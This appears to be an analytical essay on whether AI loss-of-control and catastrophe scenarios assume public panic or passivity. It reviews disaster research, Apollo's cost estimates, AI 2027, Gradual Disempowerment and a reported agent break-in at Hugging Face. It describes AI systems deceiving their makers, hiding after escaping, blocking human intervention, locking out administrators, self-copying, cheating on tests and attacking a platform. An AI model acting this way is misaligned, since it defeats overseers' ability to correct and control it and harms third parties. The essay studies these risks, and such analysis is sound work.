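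The evidence against mass panic is good for a scenario that lasts two days. If it lasts six weeks, panic in the strict sense probably still causes little of the harm, but other behaviour might cause a lot. People who run out of food may leave the city, steal or fight over a delivery. Disaster research can't rule this out, because nearly all the communities studied expected outside help. Puerto Rico, for example, received fuel, food and repair crews from the American mainland. Such help might not arrive if an AI-assisted attack disabled the grid of an entire continent.

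Lawson also worries about what governments do when they expect chaos. He cites a 2010 proposal for an "Internet kill switch", which would have let the president cut American connections to the rest of the world during a cyberattack. A government that cut communications to keep people calm during a blackout would take away their best means of finding out what had happened and where to get water. Lawson's later book has a chapter on exaggerated fears of "panic, paralysis, and social collapse".

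### Engineered disease

Biodefence planners once wrote panic into their scenarios. In June 2001, former senior officials took part in Dark Winter, an American exercise about a smallpox attack. In the scenario, anxious crowds mob vaccination clinics, and a riot outside one in Philadelphia kills two people. Smallpox has killed about 1,000 by the final session, so even if the whole riot counts as panic, it accounts for about 0.2 percent of the deaths. A critic could fairly object to the riot, but removing it would hardly change the estimate of harm.

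Thomas Glass and Monica Schoch-Spana made the objection soon afterwards in *Bioterrorism and the People* (2002). Schoch-Spana worked at the Johns Hopkins centre that had helped to run Dark Winter. She and Glass complained that planners either ignored what the public could do or "assumed that local populations would impede an effective response". They wanted health authorities to treat people as a "key partner", for example by working with civic groups and preparing families to care for patients at home. They also warned that shutting the public out could make disorder more likely.

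Their evidence included the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five people in the United States. Some people rushed to buy gas masks and antibiotics, but 70 percent of respondents to a poll that October had considered neither, according to CIDRAP's *Public could play positive role in response to bioterrorism, experts say*. Glass and Schoch-Spana thought this level of concern reasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how people would react to an unprecedented attack. The letters are also a limited test because anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so nobody had to fear catching it from their neighbours.

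The scenario in a more recent exercise doesn't depend on public panic. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which was held for 14 senior leaders and experts at that year's Munich Security Conference. In the scenario, extremists use AI tools to engineer a virus that can cause paralysis and respiratory failure. The virus infects more than 850 million people and kills 60 million. The extremists want to kill people rather than frighten them, and expect to survive on a self-sufficient rural compound.

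The deaths in this scenario come from the spread of the virus, the severity of the disease, and shortages of ventilators while the world waits for a vaccine. The scenario's outline lists no riots or flight. Flight would make little difference to the spread, because the virus has already reached 13 countries by the time the players first hear of it. Worried people could crowd the hospitals and take up staff time without panicking, and this might lead to more deaths.

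### When fear saves lives

In an epidemic, a frightened public may reduce the harm. Suppose that each infected person in a town of one million would normally infect two others, nobody is immune at the start, and there is no vaccine. Call the number each case infects at the start *R*, and the share of the town that eventually catches the disease *z*. Over the whole epidemic, the average resident is exposed about *R* × *z* times. If exposures happen at random, the chance of escaping all of them is *e* to the power of −*Rz*, so:

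*z* = 1 − *e*^(−*Rz*)

In the Munich scenario, about 7 percent of people with recorded cases die. The table uses that rate and assumes that people reduce their contacts from the start and keep them low.

| Reduction in contacts | People each case infects at the start | Share eventually infected | Deaths in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 80% | 56,000 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 73% | 51,000 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 58% | 41,000 |
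| 40% | 1.2 | 31% | 22,000 |

If fear keeps people at home enough to cut contacts by a quarter, it saves about 15,000 lives in this town. Panic would have to kill as many people to cancel that benefit, more than 80 times the number who died on the stairs at Bethnal Green. The exact figures are unreliable because real people don't mix at random and they tire of staying in. But a modeller who left out the public's fear would probably overestimate the deaths.

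Fear can also make an epidemic worse if infected people flee. In September 1994, pneumonic plague, a contagious and often fatal lung infection, broke out in the Indian city of Surat, and several hundred thousand residents, including many private doctors, left within days. This is one of the clearest modern cases of mass flight from a disease, and the doctors who abandoned their patients come close to panic as defined here. The outbreak killed only about 50 people, and the departing residents did not start large outbreaks elsewhere, but the same exodus could have been a disaster with a virus that spread more easily. Much of the economic damage to India came from other countries, which cancelled flights and restricted trade.

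### Will people follow instructions?

Surveys about hypothetical attacks suggest that planners should worry about people who do too little. Rubin, Amlôt and colleagues (2010), in *Perceptions and Reactions with Regard to Pneumonic Plague*, asked 1,005 British adults what they would do after a terrorist attack with plague. While 98 percent said they would take antimicrobial drugs, only 76 percent said they would go to a treatment centre. A plan that gives out the drugs at those centres would miss many people who are willing to take them.

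Americans seemed even less willing to turn up. Relias Media's *Truth may be the first casualty after a bioterrorism incident* reports that in a telephone survey of 2,545 adults, only two-fifths said they would go to a vaccination site during a smallpox outbreak. Three-fifths said that after the explosion of a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material, they would stay in their building for as long as officials told them to. Many people had competing duties, such as protecting their families, and the researchers found that panic, ignorance and stubbornness did not explain the reluctance. A mother in an office might well leave during a radiation alert to fetch her son from school, at some risk to both.

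These answers are weak predictions, since the respondents were not in danger when they gave them. People who doubt a vaccine in a telephone interview may change their minds when a neighbour dies. Still, if the surveys are even roughly right, the main problem would be people refusing the vaccine rather than crowds storming the clinics to get it.

For *Community Reaction to Bioterrorism* (2003), DiGiovanni, Reynolds and colleagues gave fictional news reports covering nine days of a deliberate Rift Valley fever outbreak to residents of a community in the southern United States. First responders and their partners differed in how they thought the crisis would affect family life and performance at work. If a paramedic stays home after an argument about the risk to the children, the ambulance crew is one person short even though the paramedic hasn't panicked.

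Recent exercises on AI and disease concentrate on governments and developers. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten runs of Viral Uplift, a RAND exercise in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while several states and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Their advice depended on questions such as whether AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat, and whether to restrict AI models or go after particular groups. The summary of the results does not include the public's behaviour among these questions. A short summary could easily omit public panic, so this is only modest evidence that the exercise did not rely on it.

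The public rarely appears as a partner either. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists AI-assisted biological weapons among three emergencies for which the American government should prepare. Its ten main recommendations include inspectors inside AI companies, expert hotlines and regular drills, but none is about warning people or asking for their help. Early warning of an outbreak saves few lives unless someone has also planned what to tell the families who will nurse the sick.

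### Deaths and dollars

Definitions of catastrophe in AI policy are mostly based on casualties and financial damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A California law that took effect in January 2026 sets a lower threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Neither definition includes panic itself as a harm, though deaths in a crush caused by a forged alarm could count towards OpenAI's threshold. If a person posted the alarm, the incident would probably fall outside the California definition, which covers only certain kinds of incident, such as help with biological weapons or an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

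Google DeepMind came closer to covering faked emergencies in September 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could cause severe harm by systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. But that threshold concerns manipulation, which works just as well on calm people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise has no heading for panic among its misuse risks, which include criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

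Dollar losses can be a misleading measure of catastrophe. The S&P 500 fell 0.3 percent in May 2023 after the Pentagon image spread, a paper loss of roughly $100 billion, or 100 times the Californian limit. That didn't make the image a catastrophe, because prices recovered within minutes and most of what the hurried sellers lost went to the buyers. A bank run or a fuel shortage could cause smaller but much more lasting losses.

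## Loss-of-control scenarios that mention panic or unrest

In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of twelve loss-of-control scenarios and quoted how each one ends. We can therefore count how many mention panic and check whether panic affects the estimated cost.

The count matters because critics still say that AI catastrophe scenarios assume public panic. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) responds to news that AI companies are rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. He argues that they are reusing an old script from cybersecurity policy, which "assumes the public will panic". Lawson is writing about a different kind of catastrophe, but if the assumption is widespread, it should appear in loss-of-control scenarios too.

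### How Apollo chose the twelve

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They kept passages that explained how an outcome would come about, either as a story or as a detailed argument, and that fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control. The definitions came from the European Union's code of practice, an American bill and two international groups of experts. That left 40 scenarios, including the 12 detailed enough for a cost estimate. They matched half of the 12 to existing estimates for similar events and made rough calculations for the rest.

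| Type of outcome | What happens | Estimated cost | Public reaction in the quoted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | AI wipes out humanity, in one case with biological weapons | $543.5 trillion each | None |
| Engineered pandemic | An AI secretly prepares and releases a lethal virus | $120 trillion | None |
| Economic disruption | People shut down an automated economy they have come to depend on | $16.7 trillion | Difficulty agreeing on the shutdown |
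| Engineered pandemic | An escaped AI helps terrorists to make and release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | "Chaos" |
| Infrastructure | A security AI locks administrators out of essential systems | $13.3 trillion | Loss of trust in AI |
| War | A military AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and starts a conflict | $5.5 trillion | None |
| Infrastructure | AI systems that run the power grid impose blackouts | $2.26 trillion | "Public panic", battery buying, "unrest" |
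| Manipulation | An AI email assistant gradually makes people distrust each other | $6.32 billion a year | Anxiety and distrust |
| Cybersecurity | An AI copies itself and steals billions of dollars | $3 billion | None |

Stix and colleagues call the extinction scenarios "strict" loss of control, because nobody could recover from them, and the other eight "bounded", because people could eventually contain the damage. Gruetzemacher similarly separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. Panic can change the cost only in the bounded cases. For extinction, Stix and colleagues averaged the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, with an older estimate of $600 trillion that valued each life at $50,000, and neither figure depends on how people behave before they die.

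### Two mentions in twelve

The word "panic" appears only in the blackout scenario, which also mentions unrest. One of the pandemic scenarios mentions chaos. The other ten passages contain none of these words, although some describe milder reactions.

The chaos comes from a 2024 report by Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, in which terrorist groups release AI-designed weapons around the world at the same time. The passage gives no death toll, so Stix and colleagues took "chaos" to mean something on the scale of Covid-19 and averaged two estimates of the pandemic's cost, $13.8 trillion and $15 trillion. Much of that cost came from closed businesses and people staying at home, whether under orders or out of caution. Very little came from people trampling or abandoning one another, so leaving out panic would hardly change the estimate.

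For the other pandemic, Stix and colleagues used the Black Death as a guide. They assumed that 25 to 35 percent of humanity would die, again at $50,000 per life, and estimated the cost at $120 trillion. The two pandemic estimates differ by a factor of eight, mainly because they are based on different past events. Any plausible allowance for panic would be small compared with that uncertainty.

Comparisons like these can bring public reactions into an estimate even when the scenario leaves them out. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of a shutdown of the automated economy at $16.7 trillion by applying the 15 percent fall in world output between 1929 and 1932 to today's economy. Bank runs made that depression worse, so part of that estimate reflects depositors rushing to withdraw their money. The runs were not panic in the sense used here, but a reader who looked only for the word "panic"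 would miss them.

A comparison can also inflate an estimate for reasons unrelated to how the public reacts. To estimate the damage from the security AI, Stix and colleagues imagined Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria hitting the whole United States as hard as it hit the places in its path. Maria's damage came to 87 percent of Puerto Rico's annual output, and applying that share to the whole country gives an upper estimate of $25.4 trillion. But much of a hurricane's cost comes from wrecked buildings and power lines, which an AI that locked out administrators would not destroy.

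### What the blackouts would cost

Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND published the blackout scenario in July 2025 in *Not Just Superintelligence*, an article in a RAND newsletter about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). According to RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the newsletter is meant to explore what such systems might do and how governments could respond. The scenario is therefore closer to a prompt for policy discussion than to a forecast of how crowds behave.

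It unfolds roughly like this:

1. American utilities give AI systems a great deal of control over the power grid, but the systems turn out to be pursuing the wrong target.
2. The systems use blackouts to balance the grid. These become longer and more frequent, infrastructure fails and the public panics.
3. People buy batteries, which increases demand for electricity.
4. The systems respond by taking control of power plants and limiting battery production.
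5. By 2028, some of the systems block human intervention altogether, and governments lose control. China threatens to intervene.
6. Countries remove AI from critical infrastructure, public services deteriorate and unrest grows.

The unrest comes too late to have caused the loss of control. The panic comes early enough to have caused it, but buying batteries is the only public behaviour that affects a later step.

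To estimate the scenario's cost, Stix and colleagues assumed that 5 to 15 percent of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States would go unmet for three months. They multiplied the missing electricity by the "value of lost load", an estimate of what customers lose for each megawatt-hour they need and don't get. Their figures for this value came from a study of the Texas grid and were for outages of 8 to 16 hours.

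| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demand unmet | 5% | 15% |
| Missing electricity, European Union | 33.8 million MWh | 101.25 million MWh |
| Missing electricity, United States | 48.24 million MWh | 144.72 million MWh |
| Total | 82.04 million MWh | 245.97 million MWh |
| Value of each MWh | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Cost | $0.82 trillion | $3.69 trillion |

The average is about $2.26 trillion. The paper misprints the low estimate as $0.82 billion, but the average uses the correct figure.

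If everyone shared the cuts equally, each person would lose power for 12 hours every ten days under the low estimate, or about every three days under the high one. A whole season of this would be miserable, but much less severe than weeks of continuous power loss, when food and water supplies might fail.

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* provides a rough check on Apollo's blackout figures. It estimates that an attack would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage, or about $140 per person per day. Spread over some 790 million Europeans and Americans, Apollo's figures come to roughly $230 to $340, which is higher but of the same order of magnitude.

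Apollo's calculation doesn't include panic, so the estimate stays at $2.26 trillion under the removal test and panic's share is zero. This result is weaker than it sounds, because Stix and colleagues never tried to estimate the cost of the panic.

A critic could fairly ask Kalra and Boudreaux to delete "public panic", but the estimated cost would stay much the same. American regulators typically value a life at more than $10 million. At $10 million a life, panic would have to kill 226,000 people, about 1,300 times the number who died at Bethnal Green, to do as much damage as the lost electricity. In real blackouts, most known deaths have come from illness, generator fumes and interrupted medical care.

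### Are the battery buyers panicking?

Kalra and Boudreaux mention the battery buying in the sentence after the panic, so a reader could easily take it as an example of the panic. If it were, applying the removal test would remove a step in the chain as well as a descriptive phrase.

Buying a battery when blackouts are getting longer is sensible preparation, and few people would call it panic. The battery keeps a fridge or a medical device running, and buying one doesn't break any rules or push anyone aside. In Puerto Rico, where the grid is unreliable, about one home in ten has solar panels and a battery for backup power, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Slashdot's *Virtual Power Plants*.

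The Puerto Rican batteries also help their owners' neighbours. In an emergency, a network of 69,000 of them can temporarily cover about 2 percent of the island's power needs. Daniel Haughton, a planning director at the grid operator, said they had "very certainly prevented more widespread outages". This seems to contradict the scenario, in which batteries put more strain on the grid.

Home batteries could lead a grid's AI to impose longer blackouts, or they could reduce the strain on the grid. Suppose a home uses 15 kilowatt-hours in 12 hours. If the grid's AI cuts it off for that long, the blackout saves all 15. If the home has a battery that holds 10 kilowatt-hours, the family can run the fridge and lights from it, then recharge it when the power returns. Recharging takes 11 kilowatt-hours because some energy is wasted, so the blackout saves only 4. Blackouts would then be much less effective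 at reducing consumption, and an AI system that relied on them might impose longer ones. A better-designed system could charge the same batteries when power was plentiful and draw on them when it was short. Solar panels would reduce the strain further.

The batteries in the scenario could also be disposable, since the AI systems limit battery production to save power. The extra demand would then come from factories, but buying the batteries would be just as sensible.

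Battery buying in the scenario is somewhat like a bank run, and it could escalate even if the public stayed calm. A battery is useful whatever the neighbours do, so the first buyers don't need to expect others to join them. But if each purchase lengthens the blackouts, it gives the next household more reason to buy. Once the AI systems restrict production, people also have a reason to buy before the shops run out.

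The battery buying and every later step therefore remain under the removal test. Kalra and Boudreaux could have written "public alarm" instead of "public panic" without changing anything else.

If the purchases were taken out as well, the AI systems might have escalated more slowly, since nobody would have been undoing their savings. But they were already making blackouts longer before anyone bought a battery, and a heatwave or a new cluster of data centres could also have raised demand. The main causes of the disaster are the utilities' decision to hand over control and the systems' faulty target.

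### What the count and the costs can miss

Twelve scenarios are a very small sample, and they come from only eight works. Kalra and Boudreaux wrote three of them, and Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell wrote another three. Even if the sample were random, one mention of panic in 12 scenarios would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1 percent to about 38 percent. But the sample is not random, and Stix and colleagues point out that extinction may be overrepresented because it is so easy to quantify. Without the four extinction scenarios, two of the remaining eight mention panic, unrest or chaos.

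A story that ends in a breakdown of public order is hard to price, so it would be more likely to drop out at the last stage of Stix and colleagues' selection. The 28 scenarios that dropped out there may therefore rely on panic more than the 12 that remained. The appendix quotes mainly the outcomes, so panic could still come earlier in a story. AI 2027, for example, the source of the extinction scenario with biological weapons, is much longer than the few lines that Stix and colleagues quote.

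Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic cost may not be the best measure of severity, and suggest that later researchers could use health or wellbeing instead. They value a life at $50,000 for extinction and the deadlier pandemic. At that value, a million deaths in the blackouts would add only $50 billion, or about 2 percent of the estimate, whereas at $10 million per life they would add $10 trillion, far more than the cost of the missing electricity. Because a million deaths would barely change the estimate under their method, it is not good evidence that social effects are small.

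Stix and colleagues directly estimated the cost of how the public felt only in the email scenario. They assumed that the assistant would give an extra 1 percent of American adults, or 2.74 million people, an anxiety disorder. At $2,305 each in annual medical costs, the total is $6.32 billion a year. If the blackouts made Americans anxious to the same extent for a year, the blackout estimate would rise by about 0.3 percent. But the main harm in the email scenario is that people stop trusting one another, and medical bills are a small part of what they lose when that happens. Any estimate of the cost of the unrest at the end of the blackout scenario would have the same gap.

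The sample also leaves out much of what Lawson criticises. Stix and colleagues reviewed published research and policy papers, while Lawson objects to company rehearsals and to how executives describe them to politicians and reporters. Those rehearsals and descriptions could rely on a panicking public even if the published scenarios seldom do.

Real losses of control may look different from any of these stories. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* contrasts the likely course of events with the Hollywood version, in which control disappears overnight in a "dramatic electrical grid blackout". The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that control will slip away gradually as AI systems gain influence over social and economic life and over people's decisions. If the change is that slow, the public might never face a sudden danger to flee from.

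## Loss-of-control scenarios that need the public to stay passive

If AI systems slip out of control over months or years, people have time to object. A scenario writer therefore has to explain why nobody stops the systems, and usually does so by having people fail to notice, disbelieve the warnings or act too late. Like mass panic, these are assumptions about the public. A reader can check them by reversing the removal test, adding a public that notices the danger and acts, and seeing whether the catastrophe still happens.

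### A public that objects and loses

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that take over more and more of its research. One of them, Agent-4, secretly works against the company and designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. In the "race" ending, one of the story's two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

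| Date in the story | What the public does | Could public action still change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | Most people underestimate how fast AI is improving | Yes, but few know enough to act |
| July 2027 | 60 percent disapprove of OpenBrain and 25 percent approve | Yes |
| October 2027 | A leak causes a "massive backlash", and 20 percent call AI the country's most important problem | Yes |
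| November 2027 | Most Americans support negotiating with China | Yes |
| December 2027 | People enjoy an economic boom and ignore the remaining critics | Perhaps, for the last time |
| 2028–2029 | People accept losing their jobs and live on generous payments | Probably not |
| 2030 | Most people die within hours of an AI triggering a hidden bioweapon | No |

Until the end of 2027, the public in the story is hostile to AI, mainly because people expect it to take their jobs. The story uses the word "panicking" for the AI safety community, not the public. In October, a whistleblower gives the New York Times a memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause. The White House sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain and tells the public that the company is now under proper oversight. The committee then votes 6–4 to keep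 using Agent-4. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the co-authors, summarizes the story as both countries pursuing full automation "over public objections".

A more effective public could have changed the outcome. If two committee members had switched sides, the majority would have favored stopping, and the story's other ending, in which humans stay in control, starts from this decision. China's leader is also frightened enough to offer major concessions for a pause. But the public has very little time. The leak comes in October, December is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control, and the next federal elections aren't until November 2028. During these months, a protest by OpenBrain's employees does stop the White House from replacing their chief executive.

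From 2028 the public is passive. Agent-5 manages the job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced. They also dismiss new warnings because earlier ones, about AI-made bioweapons and stock market crashes, never came true. False alarms seldom make people dismiss warnings of ordinary disasters, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so warnings of one may be easier to dismiss.

### Strikes and votes that stop working

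*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply. No AI system has to plot against anyone. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. About 60 percent of American output goes to pay for labour, a share that has been stable for over a century.

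The public's position changes in roughly this order:

1. People adopt AI because it is useful, and wages may even rise. In a simplified model in the paper, wages grow during the early years of automation and collapse before machines can do every job.
2. People stay fairly rich through investments or state payments, but their choices matter less. They still vote, while politicians increasingly rely on AI to write and carry out the laws.
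3. Some people resist. Employers can replace strikers with AI, and governments can use AI to predict protests and shut them down. Automated security forces don't refuse orders, as human soldiers sometimes do.
4. In the worst case, people can no longer afford land, energy or food.

The public could change this outcome by acting early, for example if voters and unions limited which decisions AI may make while employers still needed staff. By the third stage, public action would probably be too late. But people have the least reason to strike while their wages are rising, which is also when a strike would do the most damage.

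Strikes would give the public less power over a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies. The US federal government gets about 85 percent of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, so it could not ignore a long general strike. If taxes on AI companies brought in 85 percent instead, the same strike would threaten at most 15 percent of revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to those of oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on them for money.

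Even a successful campaign could backfire. If voters won a generous income for everyone, paid for out of AI profits, they would be better off but would rely on a state that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice all this and stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", because companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. This is a good reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but a weaker reason to expect little resistance.

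### An AI that stays hidden

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI much cleverer than people would kill everyone. The middle of the book is a story in which a company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Sable destroys humanity with a lab-engineered cancer, and AI researchers are its first targets.

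The public can't object at first because it doesn't know that Sable has escaped. Sable stays hidden while it gathers money, computers and human helpers. When the cancers spread, people put their energy into fighting the disease rather than Sable. They turn to AI for treatments and for workers to replace the sick, which gives Sable more of what it needs. By the time Sable can do without people, nothing they do makes any difference.

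Sable hides because people could still shut it down, so early discovery could have changed the ending. Public anger alone would not be enough, because someone would first have to detect an AI that can hide too well for people to find it easily.

Yudkowsky and Soares are trying to make the public less passive before anyone builds a superhuman AI. An exchange on the discussion site LessWrong involving the user dvd separates the question of whether someone will build such an AI from the question of what will happen if they do. An early disaster might affect whether anyone builds it, by leading governments to ban the technology, but would not show that people could survive the AI if someone built it anyway. But dvd thinks the questions overlap, because a very capable AI that never tried to harm anyone would be some evidence about how later systems would behave.

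### The case for expecting unrest

In an August 2026 paper, Jedlička criticizes gradual scenarios for turning people into "relatively static onlookers". His main targets are *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who compares society to a frog in slowly heating water. He argues that in both, feedback only makes the danger worse, whereas real societies also push back.

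He suggests several ways that could happen. People act on what they believe about AI, so if they blame it for layoffs, they will act on that belief even if a manager's bad decisions were the real cause. People who lose work may organise against AI, and those whose living depends on it may organise to defend it. The European Union and China may slow or steer AI in ways that the United States does not, so the loss of human influence would be uneven. Some people grow attached to AI companions, but others may rebel against machines that tell them what to do.

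Jedlička calls the possible result a "social singularity", in which the expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI development before the technology arrives. Predicting a takeover could then help prevent it. The group behind AI 2027 is attempting something like this. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the original story, and that the group now wants governments and companies to delay superintelligence until 2040.

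Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found a similar gap in the academic literature. Almost none of the 81 peer-reviewed papers they reviewed on existential risk from AI discussed the social and material conditions that AI development depends on. This supports Jedlička only indirectly, because they searched in September 2024, before *AI 2027* or *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, and excluded the books and websites where many of the best-known scenarios appear.

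The best reply to Jedlička comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* itself. Even if there is unrest, its argument gives reason to expect the unrest to fail, because protest movements have usually won when somebody needed the protesters. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, soldiers put the movement down, and the machines stayed. In 2023, Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI after a 148-day strike, at a time when the studios couldn't make their programmes without writers.

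This reply works well for the later stages of the scenario, and Jedlička concedes part of it, writing that suppressed unrest can strengthen the existing order and that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt breaks out. The reply works less well for the early stages, when most employers and governments still need people. A backlash at that point could change which jobs AI takes, who owns it and how fast it spreads. *Gradual Disempowerment* would be more convincing if it explained why the public fails to make such changes while it still can.

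### How people respond to slow threats

History gives some reason to think that people would be slow to act on warnings. In 1964 the US surgeon general reported that smoking causes lung cancer. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, and the share took roughly three decades to fall to 25 percent. Smokers faced a well-publicised danger to their own lives, but nicotine is addictive and the tobacco companies spent heavily on casting doubt on the evidence.

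People can also act quickly. In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987, governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible. Agreement was easier because few companies made those chemicals and substitutes were being developed. AI is a harder case because its makers expect enormous profits, many of its users like it, and governments fear falling behind their rivals.

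People also look to one another when deciding whether to react. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Among students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky used this experiment in a 2017 essay to argue that AI has no equivalent of a fire alarm, a signal that makes it socially acceptable for everyone to react at once. The experiment lasted minutes and is weak evidence about politics over ten years, but it is consistent with the delay researchers see after disaster warnings.

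Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology report that AI systems in commercial use have already shown some troubling behaviour, which people often dismiss as "glitches". To give policymakers a clearer signal, the researchers propose five levels of severity. At level three, people can still reverse the loss of control. At level four, they may no longer be able to, because the system is hiding what it does or working against its safeguards. Such a scale could help a government that is already watching, but it wouldn't force a reluctant government to act.

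### Would a warning shot change that?

Many people who work on AI risk hope for a "warning shot", an event that does limited harm but frightens governments into preventing something worse. *Warning shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the appeal with a personal example. Its author had known for some time that his habits were unhealthy, but he changed them only after a bad result on a blood test at work.

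A blood test is an unusually good warning because it gives one person a clear result that they can act on. A warning about AI depends on more steps. The event must do real but limited harm, people must trace it to AI, governments must agree on what it means, and they must respond before a more dangerous system appears. Such a warning can be unlikely to work even if each step is likely to succeed. With an illustrative 70 percent chance of success at each step, given success at the earlier ones, all four would succeed only 24 percent of the time.

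*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on LessWrong, considers AI-caused pandemics, military accidents and attacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will produce an adequate response. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that the signs are unlikely to be clear. Yudkowsky and Soares think there have been plenty of signs already, including Anthropic's models cheating on coding problems and an OpenAI model hacking its way through a security test.

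The effect of a warning can also fade. In 2014 the economist Justin Gallagher found that Americans bought more flood insurance in the year after a flood in their community, but that within nine years the number of policies had returned to where it would have been without the flood, even though the risk of flooding remained. A frightening AI incident might similarly make strict laws possible for a short time, and legislators who miss that chance might have to wait for another.

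### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real incident tested these ideas in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", so nobody had to argue about whether AI was responsible.

The strongest early reaction came from inside the industry. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models appeared to have reached the "critical" danger level, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. That month, more than 1,300 executives, researchers and engineers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI, according to The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026).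 The signatories included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Yet Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by early September OpenAI was announcing a major mathematical proof by an unreleased model more powerful than its leading public one.

Governments moved more slowly. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that weak safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to the newsletter Transformer. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face. None had become law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The break-in was probably not the only reason for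 these bills, since worries about jobs and other AI risks were also growing.

This response was political, not panicked or passive, but it was slow compared with events in the scenarios. In AI 2027, the last month in which people could have kept control comes only about two months after the memo leaks. On that timetable, California would have filed its lawsuit too late. If dangerous systems take ten years to arrive, the same pace might be fast enough.

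### The alarm of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post on X drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him publicly and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the reaction as an "online panic".

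There is very little evidence of panic. A view means that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several views. Axios reports alarm, argument and questions to politicians, but no fleeing, hoarding or pushing others aside. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed banning superintelligence, invited other senators to a briefing on the dangers. Most people probably read about the episode and discussed it, while a smaller number treated it as a political issue.

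Many people didn't take the warning at face value. Some saw Hubinger's post as a publicity blunder, and others as marketing by a company about to sell shares. In a related complaint, a New York legislator told Axios that month that technology companies often call for one thing in public and pay lobbyists to achieve the opposite. This suspicion is reasonable, and it creates a problem for the companies' safety researchers. They know the most about the danger, but their employers profit from making the technology sound powerful.

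Polls suggest that Americans were worried well before September. Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in 2025, up from 37 percent in 2021. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80 percent wanted AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. Neither poll measured panic, and telling an interviewer that you want rules takes little effort. Repeating a survey from just before the summer's events would better test their effect. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) could serve as the baseline, because it surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June about how they wanted the government to regulate AI and what they would give up for that regulation.

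### Votes, marches and violence

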